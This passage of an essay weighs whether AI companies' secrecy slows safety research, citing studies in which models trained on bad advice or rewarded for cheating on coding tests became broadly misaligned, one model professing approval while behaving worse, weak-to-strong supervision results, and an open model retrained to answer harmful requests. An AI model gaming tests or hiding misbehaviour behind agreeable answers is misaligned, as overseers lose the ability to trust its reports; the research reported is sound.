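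Retraining lets researchers cause a fault on purpose and study how it spreads. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) starts with OLMo 3 7B, an open model that gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, the model gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time, including to questions on quite different subjects.

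Outsiders can check companies' results in the same way. Anthropic had found that models that learn to cheat on coding tests misbehave more generally, and that telling them during training that the cheating is acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings on Meta's Llama 3.3 in *Shallow Beliefs* and published their training environment. Another outside group, which they cite, had found no benefit from the remedy on other models.

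Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful. The model expressed approval of cheating when asked, so a company that only questioned it would have thought the method had worked. But once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale against their 0.25 to 0.36.

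It is much less certain that such results apply to the strongest closed models. Anthropic tested ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential that the training closes. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong one could reach 80, a score of 0.23 means that the strong one reaches 64.6. Two researchers achieved 0.23 on small Qwen models in a week. A team of Claude models reached 0.97 in five more days, which would be 79.4 per cent in the example. But on Claude Sonnet, a model that Anthropic sells, the Claude team's method gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, according to the summary *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*.

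A later experiment went better. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten alignment failures, and that the best of them still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. Frontier models are probably many times larger than any model most outsiders can afford to retrain.

Some faults may also appear only in the most capable models. Open-weight models trail these by four months or more, so outsiders who depend on them would find such a fault late. Anthropic's own tests before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 would behave, and tests on a weaker model would have shown even less.

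Publishing weights has a downside too. The training that made gpt-oss-20b answer harmful requests was an experiment, but anyone who downloads the model can do the same to cause harm.

### Scrutiny and spillover

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues for opening frontier AI research to outsiders in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). "Safety is not secrecy," he writes. "Safety is error correction." He says medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough computing power to work near the frontier, though he admits that it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

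The September assessment has a good example of his point. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. Its staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, before METR had analysed anything. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But insiders can find errors too, since Anthropic corrected its July explanation itself.

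The usual reply is that safety methods are often trade secrets for a good reason, because some of them also make better products. The standard example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method for modern AI systems in 2017, partly to teach goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Kutasov and colleagues say that it still made up most of Claude 4's safety training.

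Anyone who published such a method would have helped rivals as well as safety researchers, which is the spillover Bostrom warned about. But the rivals' models would also have become better behaved. Not all safety methods improve the product, either. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training a model on reasoning written by a different model strengthened the intended behaviour but lowered its scores on science questions. A company gives away little commercial advantage by publishing a method like that, and even less by publishing an account of an accident, although the account may embarrass it. Secrecy has a different justification when the findings themselves are dangerous, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

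### How large is the effect?

No study seems to have measured how much secrecy slows safety research, and the available evidence is indirect. The transparency index measures disclosure, not research. Buck's estimate that inside knowledge is worth 2.5 months is a judgement rather than a measurement. The results on small and large models suggest how far outsiders' findings carry over, but the two Anthropic experiments support different conclusions.

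Publication dates give another rough measure. Anthropic credits the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, along with more routine changes, for the better behaviour of its models since Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It published the methods in May 2026, more than five months later, and de la Fuente and Conmy had tested the central idea by July. Earlier publication might therefore have let outsiders start up to five months sooner. Some of that delay was probably the time needed to run experiments and write them up, and some of the methods may be newer than Opus 4.5.

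The effect of secrecy on safety research would be hard to measure. Gross could estimate the harm from wartime secrecy because the government ended nearly all of it on one day, whereas AI companies choose when to publish. They may publish their most important safety findings first, or the most flattering ones, so comparing the research that followed published and unpublished findings would not isolate the effect of secrecy.
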